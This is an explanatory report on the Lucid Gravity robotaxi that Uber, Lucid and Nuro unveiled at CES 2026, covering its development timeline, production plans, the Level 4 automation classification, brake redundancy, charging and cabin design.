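# The Uber, Lucid and Nuro Robotaxi Unveiled at CES 2026

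## What Uber, Lucid and Nuro showed in Las Vegas

The Lucid Gravity robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver on board. Three American companies are developing it for Uber's ride-hailing app. Lucid, an electric-car maker, builds the vehicle, a version of its three-row Gravity SUV. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, supplies the system that drives it. Uber designs the passenger experience and finds the riders. Uber or its partner companies will own the cars.

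The three companies unveiled their robotaxi in Las Vegas on January 5, 2026, during CES, the yearly consumer-electronics trade show. It was on public display until January 8 in Nvidia's showcase at the Fontainebleau Hotel. The chipmaker's in-car computer, the DRIVE AGX Thor, runs Nuro's software. In a joint release published by Lucid (2026), the companies called the cars "production intent" vehicles, meaning pre-production cars whose design should match what the factory will build.

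Visitors saw a large SUV with a low unit on its roof, which the companies call the halo. Electrek's *Lucid, Uber, and Nuro unveil production-intent Gravity robotaxi with road testing underway* (2026) likened it to a cargo rack. The car's sensors, some in the halo and others in the bodywork, include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lights on the halo display the rider's initials so that riders can tell their car from identical ones nearby. The car seats up to six passengers, who can use screens to set the heat and music, contact support or ask the car to pull over. An animation shows what the sensors detect and where the car is about to go.

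Visitors can see the cabin of a parked car, but not how well its software drives. Nuro had begun autonomous tests of the robotaxi on public roads in December 2025, about a month before the unveiling. The tests used engineering prototypes with a safety operator at the wheel, a trained person who can take control.

The companies expected to open the service in the San Francisco Bay Area later in 2026. They also expected Lucid to start producing the robotaxi in Arizona that year, "pending final validation". Lucid attached the usual legal warning that investors shouldn't treat either date as a guarantee, and the companies now plan to launch the service in the first quarter of 2027. The release's headline described a "global" robotaxi, and Lucid (2025) had written about six weeks earlier of taking the cars to dozens of cities around the world, but at CES the companies gave a launch date only for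 the Bay Area.

### The three companies and their jobs

Lucid was founded in 2007 as Atieva and is based in Newark, California. It sells two luxury electric models, the Air sedan and the Gravity SUV, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns most of its shares. Lucid is small for a carmaker, with 17,840 vehicles produced in 2025, and it lost $2.7 billion in 2024. Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* says the company has struggled to raise its sales and increasingly looks to robotaxis for volume and revenue. Uber has committed to buying at least 35,000 vehicles over six years, according to Faisal (2026) in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, which is about double Lucid's 2025 production.

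Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, two engineers on Google's self-driving car project, left in 2016 to found Nuro in Mountain View, California. For years Nuro built small driverless vehicles that carried groceries and no people. It cut its staff heavily in 2022 and again in 2023, and in September 2024 it switched to licensing its driving system, the Nuro Driver, to carmakers and transport companies. At CES Ferguson called the company's self-driving technology "proven". The claim has some basis, but as Smart Cities Dive noted, the commercial record behind it came from compact delivery vehicles. Hard stops matter more with passengers aboard, and a robotaxi also has to find a safe place for them to get out.

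Uber, founded in San Francisco in 2009, runs an app that matches passengers with drivers, who mostly use their own cars. It operates in about 70 countries and had revenue of $52 billion in 2025. The Gravity programme is unfamiliar work for Uber because the cars will belong to Uber or to a fleet operator, a company that owns, charges, cleans or repairs robotaxis on Uber's behalf. Uber has also invested in both Lucid and Nuro.

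Uber, Nuro and Lucid divide the work of each trip. A passenger books through the Uber app, and Uber sends a car. On the way, Nuro's software processes the sensor data, works out what other road users are doing and picks a path. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) explains that when the car needs to slow for someone on a crosswalk, Nuro's system requests a certain rate of deceleration, and Lucid's vehicle splits the braking between its electric motors and its hydraulic brakes. The rear screen, which Uber designed, shows the passenger that the car is waiting for a pedestrian. After the passenger gets out, Uber or a fleet operator is responsible for charging and cleaning the car.

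### What Level 4 means

The companies describe the Nuro Driver as a Level 4 system. The levels come from a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2021. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* stresses that the scale classifies features rather than whole cars. The same car could have a Level 2 feature for the freeway and a Level 4 feature for one part of town.

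When a driver switches on a Level 2 feature on the freeway, the car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver still has to watch the road the whole time and step in immediately if the car makes a mistake.

The traffic backs up, and the commuter switches on a Level 3 feature made for traffic jams. The car does all the driving while the jam lasts, so the commuter can answer email. When the road clears, the car sounds an alert and the commuter has to take the wheel again.

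In a Level 4 robotaxi, the passenger can fall asleep and doesn't need a driving licence. If the car meets fog that the system can't handle, it has to bring itself to a safe stop, because there may be no one on board who can take over.

People misunderstand the step from Level 3 to Level 4 more often than any other. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), features at both levels perform the complete driving task, so a passenger watching a short stretch might notice no difference. When something goes wrong, a Level 3 feature relies on a person as the backup, while a Level 4 system is its own backup. SAE International (2021) listed clearer wording on this boundary among the chief changes in that year's revision. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* makes a similar distinction in everyday terms, separating trips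 on which a person may have to drive "to maintain safety" from those on which a person may have to drive only to reach the destination.

Removing the human backup also confines Level 4 to particular places and conditions. A Level 3 developer can have the car hand an awkward situation to the driver. A Level 4 developer needs good grounds to believe that the car will either cope with whatever it meets or stop safely, and nobody can establish that for every road in all weathers. So the developer limits what the car can meet by designing the feature for particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, which engineers call its operational design domain. Newly Possible gives the example of a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather.

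Limiting a car's speed can greatly shorten its braking distance, which grows with the square of speed under the same braking force. A car doing 65 mph needs about twice the braking distance of one doing 45 mph, since (65/45)² is roughly 2.1, and its sensors have to detect a stalled vehicle that much farther ahead.

In May 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Nuro to test the Lucid Gravity without a safety operator in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at up to 45 mph, day or night, Electrek reported. This excludes normal freeway driving and the city of San Francisco, which is its own county. The driverless tests that the companies announced in November cover only Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. These limits apply to testing and may not match what the system could handle. But passengers should expect the service to cover much less than the whole San Francisco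 Bay Area at first.

These limits can also tighten. In November 2026 the same department barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from driverless freeway driving in California, and Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway rides across the United States. Its cars were still Level 4, but they had fewer roads open to them.

The level describes what the maker designed the system to do, which is why Nuro could call its system Level 4 in January with an operator at the wheel of every prototype. It does not measure safety, so a badly made system can still be Level 4. Level 4 also allows remote human help. The 2021 revision of the standard added definitions for remote support, and someone in an office may advise the car when it cannot determine how to get around a blocked lane.

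### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

At the time of the unveiling, Reuters' *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year* (2026) placed the partnership alongside Waymo and Tesla in the race to run robotaxis on a large scale. By late 2026, Amazon's Zoox had joined them. Kothari counts Waymo, Tesla and Zoox as the few companies selling rides without a driver in the United States.

Waymo, the main competitor, is well ahead. It said in October 2026 that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and Faisal points out that it already sells driverless rides in the part of the Bay Area where Nuro is testing. When California first let Waymo test without safety drivers, in October 2018, Waymo named Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos and Palo Alto as places it would cover. Nuro began testing the driverless Gravity in the same four cities eight years later. That doesn't put Nuro eight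 years behind, since Waymo took years to get from that permit to a large paid service and Nuro may well move faster.

As of November 2026, Tesla ran its service without a supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. In the Bay Area, where Uber wants to launch, Tesla still put a safety driver in every car, so those cars aren't yet robotaxis by the definition used here. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026.

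The rivals also organise the work differently. Tesla and Zoox each make their own vehicle and driving system, while Waymo develops its driving system and fits it to other manufacturers' cars. All three offer rides through their own apps, though Uber's app also carries some Waymo and Zoox cars in certain cities. The Gravity will be available only through Uber. Lucid and Nuro have no taxi customers, so this arrangement spares them the expense of finding passengers. But the launch depends on all three companies, and a late factory, an unfinished driving system or an unready fleet depot could each delay it.

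### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

As late as June, according to Faisal, the companies still planned to launch in the Bay Area before the end of 2026.

- July 17, 2025: The companies announce their partnership, with a first launch expected in a major US city in 2026, according to O’Melveny (2025), Lucid's law firm.
- September 2025: Lucid delivers the first test cars to Nuro.
- October 29, 2025: Uber's choice of the Bay Area as its first market becomes public, in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) among other reports.
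- December 2025: Nuro starts autonomous tests on Bay Area roads, with safety operators.
- January 5, 2026: The companies unveil the robotaxi at CES and give 2026 as the launch year.
- April 13, 2026: Nuro confirms the start of Bay Area test rides for selected riders, as Electrek (2026) reports; safety operators stay at the wheel.
- May 2026: California permits Nuro to test the Gravity without a safety operator, the subject of Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*.
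- June 2026: The companies choose Houston as their second city, as reported in dpa-AFX's *Uber, Nuro And Lucid To Launch Robotaxi Service In Houston By 2027* (2026).
- November 24, 2026: The companies announce driverless testing in the Bay Area and give the first quarter of 2027 as the new launch date.
- Early December 2026: The public still can't book a Gravity robotaxi, and Uber employees are next in line for driverless rides.

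## What "production-intent" means and how the car is to be built

The label "production-intent" describes a car's design, not how that particular car was built. Technicians can build a production-intent car by hand in a workshop, months before the factory has the tools to make another. A company can also apply the label to its own car without asking a regulator or passing a test.

### From prototype to series production

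Carmakers usually build several kinds of car before the finished model. The names for these vary between companies, but the order is fairly stable.

| Kind of car | Purpose | The Gravity robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Concept car | Showing an idea that the company may never build | No example; the Gravity SUV was already on sale |
| Engineering prototype | Finding out which parts and layouts work | The cars Nuro began to receive in September 2025 |
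| Pre-production ("beta") car | Testing the near-final design as a whole | Probably the cars at CES in January 2026 |
| Production-validation car | Checking that the factory can reproduce the design reliably | The cars Nuro had begun to receive by August 2026 |
| Series-production car | Daily work for paying customers | Lucid's target is late 2026 |

Uber and Lucid wrote their own version of this ladder into the production agreement they signed on July 16, 2025. Lucid attached a partly redacted copy to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. The ladder starts with the Base Vehicle, the ordinary Gravity as certified for sale in North America. Lucid develops the Gravity Plus from this car for Uber. The Gravity Plus has to meet Nuro's hardware specifications, Uber's specifications, Lucid's quality standards and warranty, and the safety rules wherever Lucid delivers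 it.

The agreement names two kinds of pre-production car. An Alpha Vehicle is a prototype of the Gravity Plus. A Beta Vehicle is "built to the intended specifications" and has the self-driving hardware on board, so engineers can test nearly every feature of the production car.

The CES cars seem to fit the contract's definition of a Beta Vehicle best, since the companies presented them as the intended design with the sensors in place. But the companies didn't use that term in January, and a car on a show stand doesn't have to do everything a Beta Vehicle does. The engineering prototypes on Bay Area roads that week were less advanced.

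The difference between a Beta Vehicle and a series car is partly legal. Lucid must certify that each Gravity Plus it delivers meets motor vehicle safety standards, but the agreement exempts Alpha and Beta Vehicles. It also bars Uber from selling or transferring those cars to anyone except Nuro. Redactions hide some of the wording around both rules, but under the public text, a fleet operator could not buy a Beta Vehicle even if it were almost identical to a finished robotaxi.

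### The test fleet

The first delivery to Nuro was a single SUV (McDee, 2025), while the plan called for 20,000. In January, ABC15's *Lucid to begin Arizona production of robotaxis with Uber and Nuro* reported that more than 100 Gravitys would join the fleet in the coming months.

Lucid reported in its August 4 *Form 8-K* (2026) that the fleet had "nearly 100 vehicles" across the Bay Area and Houston. According to Kothari, it had passed 100 by November 24, but the same article also says that more than 100 cars had been testing since January. Lucid's August count makes the January date unlikely. The fleet probably grew through the year and reached 100 some time after the summer.

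The August filing also gave the first news of cars from a later stage, reporting that Lucid had begun delivering "production-validation" Gravitys to Nuro. In carmaking, this term usually means that engineers have moved from testing the design to testing whether the factory can build it consistently with its real tools, suppliers and staff.

A technician building a prototype by hand can take half an hour to line up a camera bracket perfectly, but a worker on a moving assembly line has perhaps a minute. If the camera ends up pointing one degree to the side, the car will misplace an object 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres, roughly half a lane, unless calibration corrects the error. Engineers can't learn from a hand-built prototype how often cameras will be misaligned in production.

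Kothari adds that all the cars in the driverless tests have better hardware and software than those in the previous phase. They may be the production-validation cars, or older cars with new parts. Either way, the equipment on the test cars was still changing well after the companies began using the term "production intent".

### On the assembly line or afterwards

Lucid and Nuro made their first prototype by adding equipment to a finished car. Lucid built a Gravity in Casa Grande, Arizona, and shipped it to its headquarters in Newark, California. EVMagz reports that Nuro's engineers installed the sensors and other hardware there. The car then went to Nuro's site in Santa Clara, where engineers integrated the driving software and began validation tests.

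This method is sensible for a single car but awkward for thousands, because technicians generally have to remove trim and ceiling lining fitted a few days earlier to run power and data cables from the roof to the computer. Then they put it all back and check that they haven't caused a rattle or a leak.

Lucid plans to install the hardware in the series cars "right on the line" in Casa Grande (Lucid, 2025). On an assembly line, workers can lay the extra cables while the body is still open and fit the spoiler and fender sensors along with the panels that hold them. According to Lucid's *Compromise Nothing* (2026), the halo attaches to the roof using the mounts that the Gravity already has for a roof rack, so Lucid didn't have to redesign the body structure. Lucid has to inspect and test each car before it leaves the factory.

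Nuro adds its self-driving software last. Under the production agreement, the self-driving hardware includes each component's firmware but not the software that drives the car. Once Nuro integrates that software, the Gravity Plus becomes what the agreement calls an Integrated Vehicle. Nuro also sends later updates over the air, and Lucid neither tests nor installs them. Lucid therefore builds an SUV that a person can drive, with the self-driving hardware already in place.

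Assembly-line installation saves the labour of taking finished cars apart, but Lucid or its suppliers have to pay for the tools first. If the tools cost $20 million, a figure invented for illustration, they would add $200,000 to the cost of each car in a run of 100, but only $1,000 in a run of 20,000. The method is therefore cheap only if Lucid builds a lot of robotaxis. The real saving isn't public because the companies redacted the price formula.

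The gain in quality comes mostly from workers fitting the same part the same way each time. Lucid also has to build the Gravity Plus to standards "substantially similar" to those for the ordinary Gravity, and keep records that trace parts to individual cars, which helps if a batch of parts is faulty.

But a wrong setting on the line can affect every car until someone notices, while a badly trained technician in a workshop might spoil a few. Lucid's recent record gives some reason for caution. *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a supplier's problem with second-row seats held up Gravity deliveries for 29 days early in 2026. WardsAuto reports that in August Lucid's management admitted it had responded too slowly to quality issues.

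Some problems will come from the car and the software together. For example, a robotaxi might brake slightly late, but only when Nuro's software is driving. Under the production agreement, one test is to remove the software from a sound Gravity Plus and try to reproduce the problem. If the problem disappears and the software isn't solely to blame, Lucid helps look for the root cause, and Uber and Lucid divide responsibility for the correction according to fault. Installing the hardware at the factory should make such disputes easier to settle, because every car starts from the same known state, but it doesn't prevent them.

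The unchanged body is a clear advantage for repairs, because a mechanic who can straighten the frame of a family's Gravity can do the same for a robotaxi. For work outside the warranty, Lucid has agreed to supply the spare parts it generally offers for the ordinary car, subject to availability. The hidden sensors can complicate repairs. A scraped fender on a normal SUV may need only paint, but on the robotaxi someone may also have to check and recalibrate the sensor behind it. A sensor pod on the outside of a car can be quicker to replace, though Lucid mocks rival robotaxis in its blog post for sensors that look like afterthoughts.

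The robotaxi's future also depends on the family SUV whose body it shares. Lucid may stop making the ordinary Gravity whenever it chooses, and if it does, it may also stop making the Gravity Plus after giving Uber notice.

### How firm the production plan was

The phrase "production intent" may suggest a firmer promise than the companies made at CES, where they said they expected production to start in 2026 only if the car passed its final validation. Lucid's agreement with Uber requires it to use "all commercially reasonable efforts" to start on schedule, which means Lucid must make a serious attempt but doesn't guarantee the date. Lucid must also tell Uber promptly if it expects a delay.

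Uber and Lucid wrote in July 2025 that they expected Nuro's hardware specifications to change during testing, and they set up a formal procedure for agreeing on changes. A production-intent design under this contract is better understood as the current best version than as a final one, since the companies can still change it if a test goes badly.

The label also applies only to Lucid's share of the work. Under the agreement, Nuro alone has to show that the car meets the requirements for driving itself, so Lucid could start production and deliver good vehicles that aren't yet ready to carry passengers without a driver.

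### Lucid's output in 2026

Lucid began the year aiming to build 25,000 to 27,000 vehicles of all kinds, at least 40% more than in 2025, but has since withdrawn that target. Lambert's quarterly figures show production falling as Lucid tried to sell the cars it had already built.

| Quarter of 2026 | Vehicles built | Vehicles delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5,500 | 3,093 |
| Second | 4,774 | 3,953 |
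| Third | 2,954 | 3,806 |
| Total | 13,228 | 10,852 |

To reach even 25,000 vehicles for the year, Lucid would have to build 11,772 in the fourth quarter, about four times its third-quarter output. It will almost certainly miss the original target by a wide margin.

Lucid cut production deliberately. It removed the second shift at Casa Grande in June, when it laid off 18% of its staff, and the factory was still on one shift in October, according to *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026). Third-quarter production was 24% lower than a year earlier on the published figures, but Lambert calculates a fall of about 40% when both quarters include the cars Lucid sends to Saudi Arabia for final assembly.

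Casa Grande should have enough space for robotaxis. WardsAuto puts the factory's capacity at 90,000 vehicles a year, and the original plan for 20,000 Gravity Plus cars over six years works out at about 3,300 a year, less than 4% of that. But 3,300 is more than Lucid built of all its models in the third quarter, so a full robotaxi programme would add a lot of work for a factory on one shift. Lucid would probably need more staff and parts while trying to save cash.

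On its results call in early 2026, Lucid's management said that robotaxi deliveries would be limited that year and would matter more in later years, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Lucid Group Inc (LCID) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In August, Webull reported that Lucid expected regular robotaxi production to begin in the fourth quarter, while WardsAuto wrote that the project would start ramping up in January. The two dates can both be right, because factories commonly build a small number of cars first to look for problems and then speed up.

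Lucid has changed its overall target but has not officially moved the start of robotaxi production. As of early December, there is no confirmation that production has begun. Kothari's account of the November 24 announcement covers the driverless tests and the new launch date but does not mention a start of series production. Lucid has until December 31 to begin on schedule. If it then increases production in January as planned, it will have at most three months to supply series-built cars before the end of the quarter in which Uber wants to open the service.

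## The car: backup controls, cabin and rider information

The robotaxi keeps the ordinary Gravity's steering wheel. SFist (2026) noted after CES that the wide dashboard display sits behind a wheel "where no driver will be sitting". On a driverless trip, the car has to stay under control by itself if a part breaks, and passengers can't ask a driver why it has stopped if there is no obvious reason.

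### Why the car needs backups

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup when power assistance fails. An electric motor helps steer, and a powered booster multiplies the force of the driver's foot on the brake. If either fails, most cars still have a physical link from the steering wheel to the front wheels and from the pedal to the brakes. Steering or braking then takes more effort, but the driver can usually pull over.

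Those links are useless when no one is in the driver's seat. A driverless car steers and brakes by electrical command, so one failed motor or broken wire could leave it with no steering or no brakes. Kothari (2025), in *Why Uber Picked The Lucid Gravity As Its Next-Gen Robotaxi*, says a robotaxi therefore needs redundant steering and braking systems, duplicate control units and extra communication pathways.

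Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can keep working safely after one part fails. Many machines only need to be fail-safe, meaning they go into a harmless state when something breaks. An elevator, for example, can clamp its brakes and stop between floors. A car in the middle lane at 45 mph can't just shut down, because it needs its steering and brakes until it reaches a safe place to stop.

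A second braking unit helps much less if it depends on the same battery and cable as the first. If a hypothetical fleet makes 200,000 trips a day and a braking unit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any trip, the fleet would have a brake failure about every five days. With a second unit that fails independently, both would fail on the same trip about once in 13,700 years. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both units, such as a shared power supply, the fleet would lose all its braking on some trip about every 500 days.

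The Gravity has two low-voltage batteries, one near each front suspension tower. Firefighters have to disconnect or cut the negative cables of both to shut the low-voltage system down, according to instructions from Lucid's emergency guide reproduced in Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) for Texas. This is better evidence than a sales page because people might get hurt if the instructions were wrong, but it doesn't establish that either battery could run the steering and brakes alone.

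Less has been published about the communication paths. NVIDIA's *A Force to Be Reckoned With*, from 2022, says Lucid's dual-rail power system and "Ethernet Ring" provide redundancy for braking and steering. Dual-rail power means two separate supply circuits. In a ring network, the cables form a loop, so if one breaks, messages can travel the other way round. NVIDIA is a Lucid supplier, and it published this description a little over three years before the robotaxi appeared.

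Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026), a post on the company's site, is the fullest account of the robotaxi itself. Lucid says it designed backup steering and braking into the Gravity from the earliest stages, and mentions duplicate sensors for steering angle and turning force, with continuous self-checks. If one sensor reads 5 degrees and the other reads 15, the car can at least detect that one of them is wrong. Lucid doesn't describe the steering motors or explain how the car would steer if one failed.

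Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, told investors in December 2025 that the Gravity needed "minimal changes" to become a robotaxi, Kothari reports. If so, Lucid avoided an expensive retrofit. *Inside Lucid’s autonomy-ready architecture for next-gen robotaxi operations* (Awan, 2026), a trade magazine article, repeats many of the company's engineering claims, but it credits Lucid's news feed as its source, so it isn't independent confirmation. Most of the public evidence for the backups comes from Lucid and its partners.

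### One brake failure, with and without a driver

In a hypothetical example, two cars are approaching a red light at 45 mph when the main electronic brake unit fails in each. One has a driver, and the other is a generic fail-operational robotaxi, used here because Lucid hasn't published a full diagram of the Gravity's brakes.

In the first car, a warning light comes on and the brake pedal suddenly feels hard. The driver might need a second and a half to understand what has happened, and the car covers 30 metres in that time. The driver then presses much harder, and the brake fluid carries the force of one leg to the brakes, slowing the car. The driver looks for a gap, steers to the curb and calls a tow truck.

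If the robotaxi's first brake unit stops sending its regular signal, a second unit with its own power supply detects this and takes over. At about 70 km/h, the car travels 2 metres if the switch takes a tenth of a second. The driving software receives a new figure for how hard the car can brake, so it slows down and leaves a longer gap to the car in front. It also has to end the trip soon, because the backup is the only brake unit left.

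Nuro's published policy roughly fits this sequence. Nuro says its vehicles can keep operating safely after a single fault, and that after a "significant" fault they switch on their hazard lights and come to a safe stop. It doesn't define "significant". Lucid says a fail-operational braking pathway keeps stopping performance "stable and reliable" if a component fails, but gives no figure for how hard the car can brake on that pathway.

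Developers also have to decide where the car should stop. In its safety guidelines for partners, Uber (2025) gives examples of what developers have done, including stopping in the lane, stopping out of the lane of travel, and returning to a location while the car operates with reduced capability. Uber doesn't require any of these. Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged car, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. Pulling over is usually safer for the passengers, but the steering and sensors have to keep working for longer.

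### From Nuro's request to Lucid's brakes

Nuro's software brakes by requesting a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's vehicle works out how to achieve it. Nuro could in principle have specified brake-line pressure instead, but the right pressure changes from one stop to the next. This is because a full car needs more braking force than an empty one, and the electric motors can help slow the car by running as generators only if the battery has room for the energy.

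Suppose Nuro's software detects someone stepping onto a crosswalk and requests a deceleration of 3 m/s², which means slowing by 3 metres per second every second. If the car and its passengers weigh 3,000 kilograms, this takes 9,000 newtons of force. The motors might provide 6,000 and the hydraulic brakes the other 3,000. With a nearly full battery, the motors might provide only 1,000, leaving 8,000 to the hydraulic brakes. (These are round numbers, not Lucid's.) The software makes the same request in both cases, and the passengers shouldn't feel a difference.

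The arrangement suits Nuro because it licenses its software to other companies and would rather not manage the brake hydraulics of every model. But the software then depends on accurate information from the car. If it plans to decelerate at 6 m/s² and the brakes can deliver only 4, the car will start braking too late. Lucid says that duplicate pressure and position sensors keep the measurement of available braking force accurate.

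The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A speed of 45 mph is 20.1 metres per second.

| Deceleration | Distance to stop from 45 mph | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² (firm braking) | 67 metres | 6.7 seconds |
| 6 m/s² (emergency braking) | 34 metres | 3.4 seconds |

Each half second of delay before the brakes act adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. These figures are for stops from 45 mph, the top speed California's permit allows in Nuro's driverless tests and the maximum Nuro set for the driverless Gravity in its Texas plan.

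The table also shows why a working backup isn't enough by itself. If a fault halved the car's maximum braking from 6 to 3 m/s², an emergency stop from 45 mph would take 67 metres instead of 34. To stop within the original 34 metres, the car could be going no faster than about 32 mph. So after a brake fault, the software should slow the car at once, even if the road ahead is clear.

The gentler stop is nicer for passengers, and the software can choose it more often if it detects hazards early. Lucid promises that deceleration will always feel "deliberate and smooth", but this is still an ambition. GeekRadar pointed out in November that the start of driverless tests brought no rider-experience data to check it against. Waymo, which has far more experience, is more careful and warns riders in its *Fully autonomous FAQs* that they might notice more sudden braking than they're used to.

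### Range and charging over a working day

The 450-mile range often quoted in articles about the robotaxi is the official rating for the two-row Gravity Grand Touring on the smaller wheels. A car for six passengers presumably needs three rows. The table combines range figures from CarGurus with charging times from InsideEVs, both for the versions sold to the public.

| Version | Battery | Range, smaller wheels | Range, larger wheels | Time to add 200 miles |
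|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touring | 89 kWh | 337 miles | 301 miles | 15 minutes |
| Grand Touring, three rows | 123 kWh | 437 miles | 386 miles | Under 11 minutes |
| Grand Touring, two rows | 123 kWh | 450 miles | 407 miles | Under 11 minutes |

These are 2026 figures, but Kelley Blue Book's *2027 Lucid Gravity Specs, Features & Options* lists the same maximum ranges. Range may be lower in real driving; Edmunds got 400 miles from a Grand Touring rated at 450, which is 11% less. Lucid didn't say which battery the robotaxi uses when it unveiled the car, and Kothari notes that it hasn't said how the extra weight of the self-driving equipment affects range.

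A robotaxi that averages 12 mph, including waits, would cover 240 miles in 20 hours of service. Fleet operators would probably charge it from about 10% to 80%, since charging slows a lot above 80%. That 70% of the battery gives a three-row Grand Touring with the larger wheels 270 miles of range, based on the official rating, so one charge would seem to cover the day.

But a taxi also uses energy when it isn't moving. If the computer, sensors and air conditioning together drew an assumed 2 kilowatts, they would use 40 kWh in 20 hours, about a third of the Grand Touring's battery. The car would then need roughly 1.4 of those 10-to-80% charges a day, and a Touring would need about 1.8. In city work, the equipment's power draw could matter more than its weight.

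Charging time also depends heavily on the charger. According to EV Database's *Lucid Gravity Grand Touring (MY26-27)*, going from 10% to 80% takes 109 minutes on a 50 kW charger, 45 minutes at 150 kW and 27 minutes at 350 kW. The Gravity can charge at up to 400 kW, but only on a 1,000-volt charger. It is limited to 225 kW on the 500-volt Tesla Superchargers that InsideEVs lists.

A depot with 100 robotaxis, each needing one such charge during ten quiet hours, would need at least 20 of the 50 kW chargers but only five of the 350 kW ones. The five fast chargers would take up less space, but the depot may have to pay for a bigger grid connection because together they could draw 1,750 kW, compared with 1,000 kW for the 20 slow ones.

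Lucid argues that the Gravity's range and charging speed reduce its time off the road, and Kothari agrees that they could keep a car earning fares for longer. This is probably right for a car that runs low at the start of the evening rush, when it would miss far fewer fares during an 11-minute charging stop than a 45-minute one. Fast charging matters less at four in the morning, when few people want a ride.

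### Seats, screens and controls

The standard Gravity has five or seven seats. The robotaxi carries six passengers, so it probably uses the seven-seat version, with passengers in every seat except the driver's.

Uber's present rules wouldn't let a group that size use them. *The future just pulled up*, Uber's general guide to robotaxi rides, sets a maximum of three riders, all in the back seat. It also excludes requests for UberXL, Uber's service for larger groups, from robotaxi matching. The guide isn't specific to the Gravity, and Uber may well write new rules before the launch.

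Lucid made the cabin tougher for robotaxi service, with fixed cup-holder trays, secured armrests and a simpler centre console. Hardeep Singh, its chief engineer for rideshare products, said the team wanted to reduce the number of things that could fail. With no driver who might notice a broken armrest or a spilled drink before the next passenger gets in, a robotaxi has to rely partly on interior cameras. Uber says its partners use them to check that cars are clean and to find lost items, and that staff review footage only as needed.

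The robotaxi keeps the ordinary Gravity's 34-inch front display, which now shows Uber's interface next to an animation of what the car detects and plans to do. In a Lucid photograph, a rear screen shows a greeting with the passenger's name above a "Start ride" button. A button like that would let a passenger finish buckling a child's seat before the car moves.

Uber designed this software to work in different companies' robotaxis, so that someone who has learned to turn down the heat in a Gravity won't have to learn again in another company's car. In February 2026 Uber announced that the Gravity would be the first car to have the software on its tablets, with Nuro supplying the live picture of the driving.

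The controls for heat and music should work as they do in any car. When a passenger asks the car to pull over, however, the software still has to find somewhere safe to stop. A car in the left lane at 45 mph may first have to cross two lanes and pass a bus stop, and even firm braking in a straight line takes 67 metres from that speed. Because stopping can take a while, it helps if a passenger who feels carsick presses the pull-over button early.

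The roof lights display the rider's initials to help them find the car, and show the status of the ride from pickup to drop-off. Initials won't always be enough, since two riders waiting in the same place could share them. Uber's guide tells riders to check the licence plate and model against the app, then unlock the car with their phone. They have seven minutes to get in. The app also has a horn button, which may help more than the lights in a crowded parking lot.

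In April, Uber employees began taking rides with safety operators on board, partly to test pickups. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* describes pickup and drop-off as among the most technically demanding parts of the service.

### When a trip goes wrong

In theory, the cabin works well for a healthy passenger who can see the screen and has an uneventful trip, but it is less suited to other trips.

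Lucid has released an image of a screen that reads "Waiting for pedestrians" while the car prepares to turn right. GeekRadar points out that a passenger looking out of a side window might not see the person in front of the SUV, and so might not know why it had stopped. The message is easy to write because the exact reason for the wait is already available in the software.

Under Nuro's Texas plan, a car that meets heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice stops until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control. That could take two minutes or an hour, so passengers need to know how long the wait might be and whether it's safe to get out. The companies haven't shown what the screen would display during such a stop, or during one caused by a faulty sensor. Uber says its remote assistance staff can communicate with both the rider and the driving system, and that it can send a human driver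 in bad weather where appropriate. During a long stop, speaking to a person and getting a second car would help the rider more than better graphics on the screen.

In a medical emergency, such as chest pains, the best option for a passenger who can still use a phone is to call 911. Uber support staff are also available through the app at any hour. A human driver might go to a hospital or pull over and wait for an ambulance, depending on which was closer. Neither Uber's rider guide nor Nuro's plan explains whether a remote worker can redirect the car to a hospital.

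A passenger who loses consciousness is in more danger. Uber lists help in emergencies among the uses of the cabin cameras, but if staff look at footage only as needed, someone first has to notice the emergency. The microphones come on when a rider calls support, so they won't pick up a collapse before then. Uber asks its partners to consider how passengers can reach remote help in an emergency, but that doesn't cover a passenger who is unable to call for it.

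Nuro's plan is much more detailed about crashes. A remote specialist calls local emergency services if a crash requires them, a Nuro team member comes to the scene, and the car won't try to drive itself away. Whenever the Gravity stops for an emergency vehicle, it disables its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights, which should make it safer for a crew to approach. The plan also includes a warning that the outside door handles stop working once rescuers cut the cables of both low-voltage batteries.

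A door left open by a passenger could take a robotaxi out of service for an hour. A taxi driver would simply shut it, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so. The car can't safely leave with the door open, and it may be blocking a lane.

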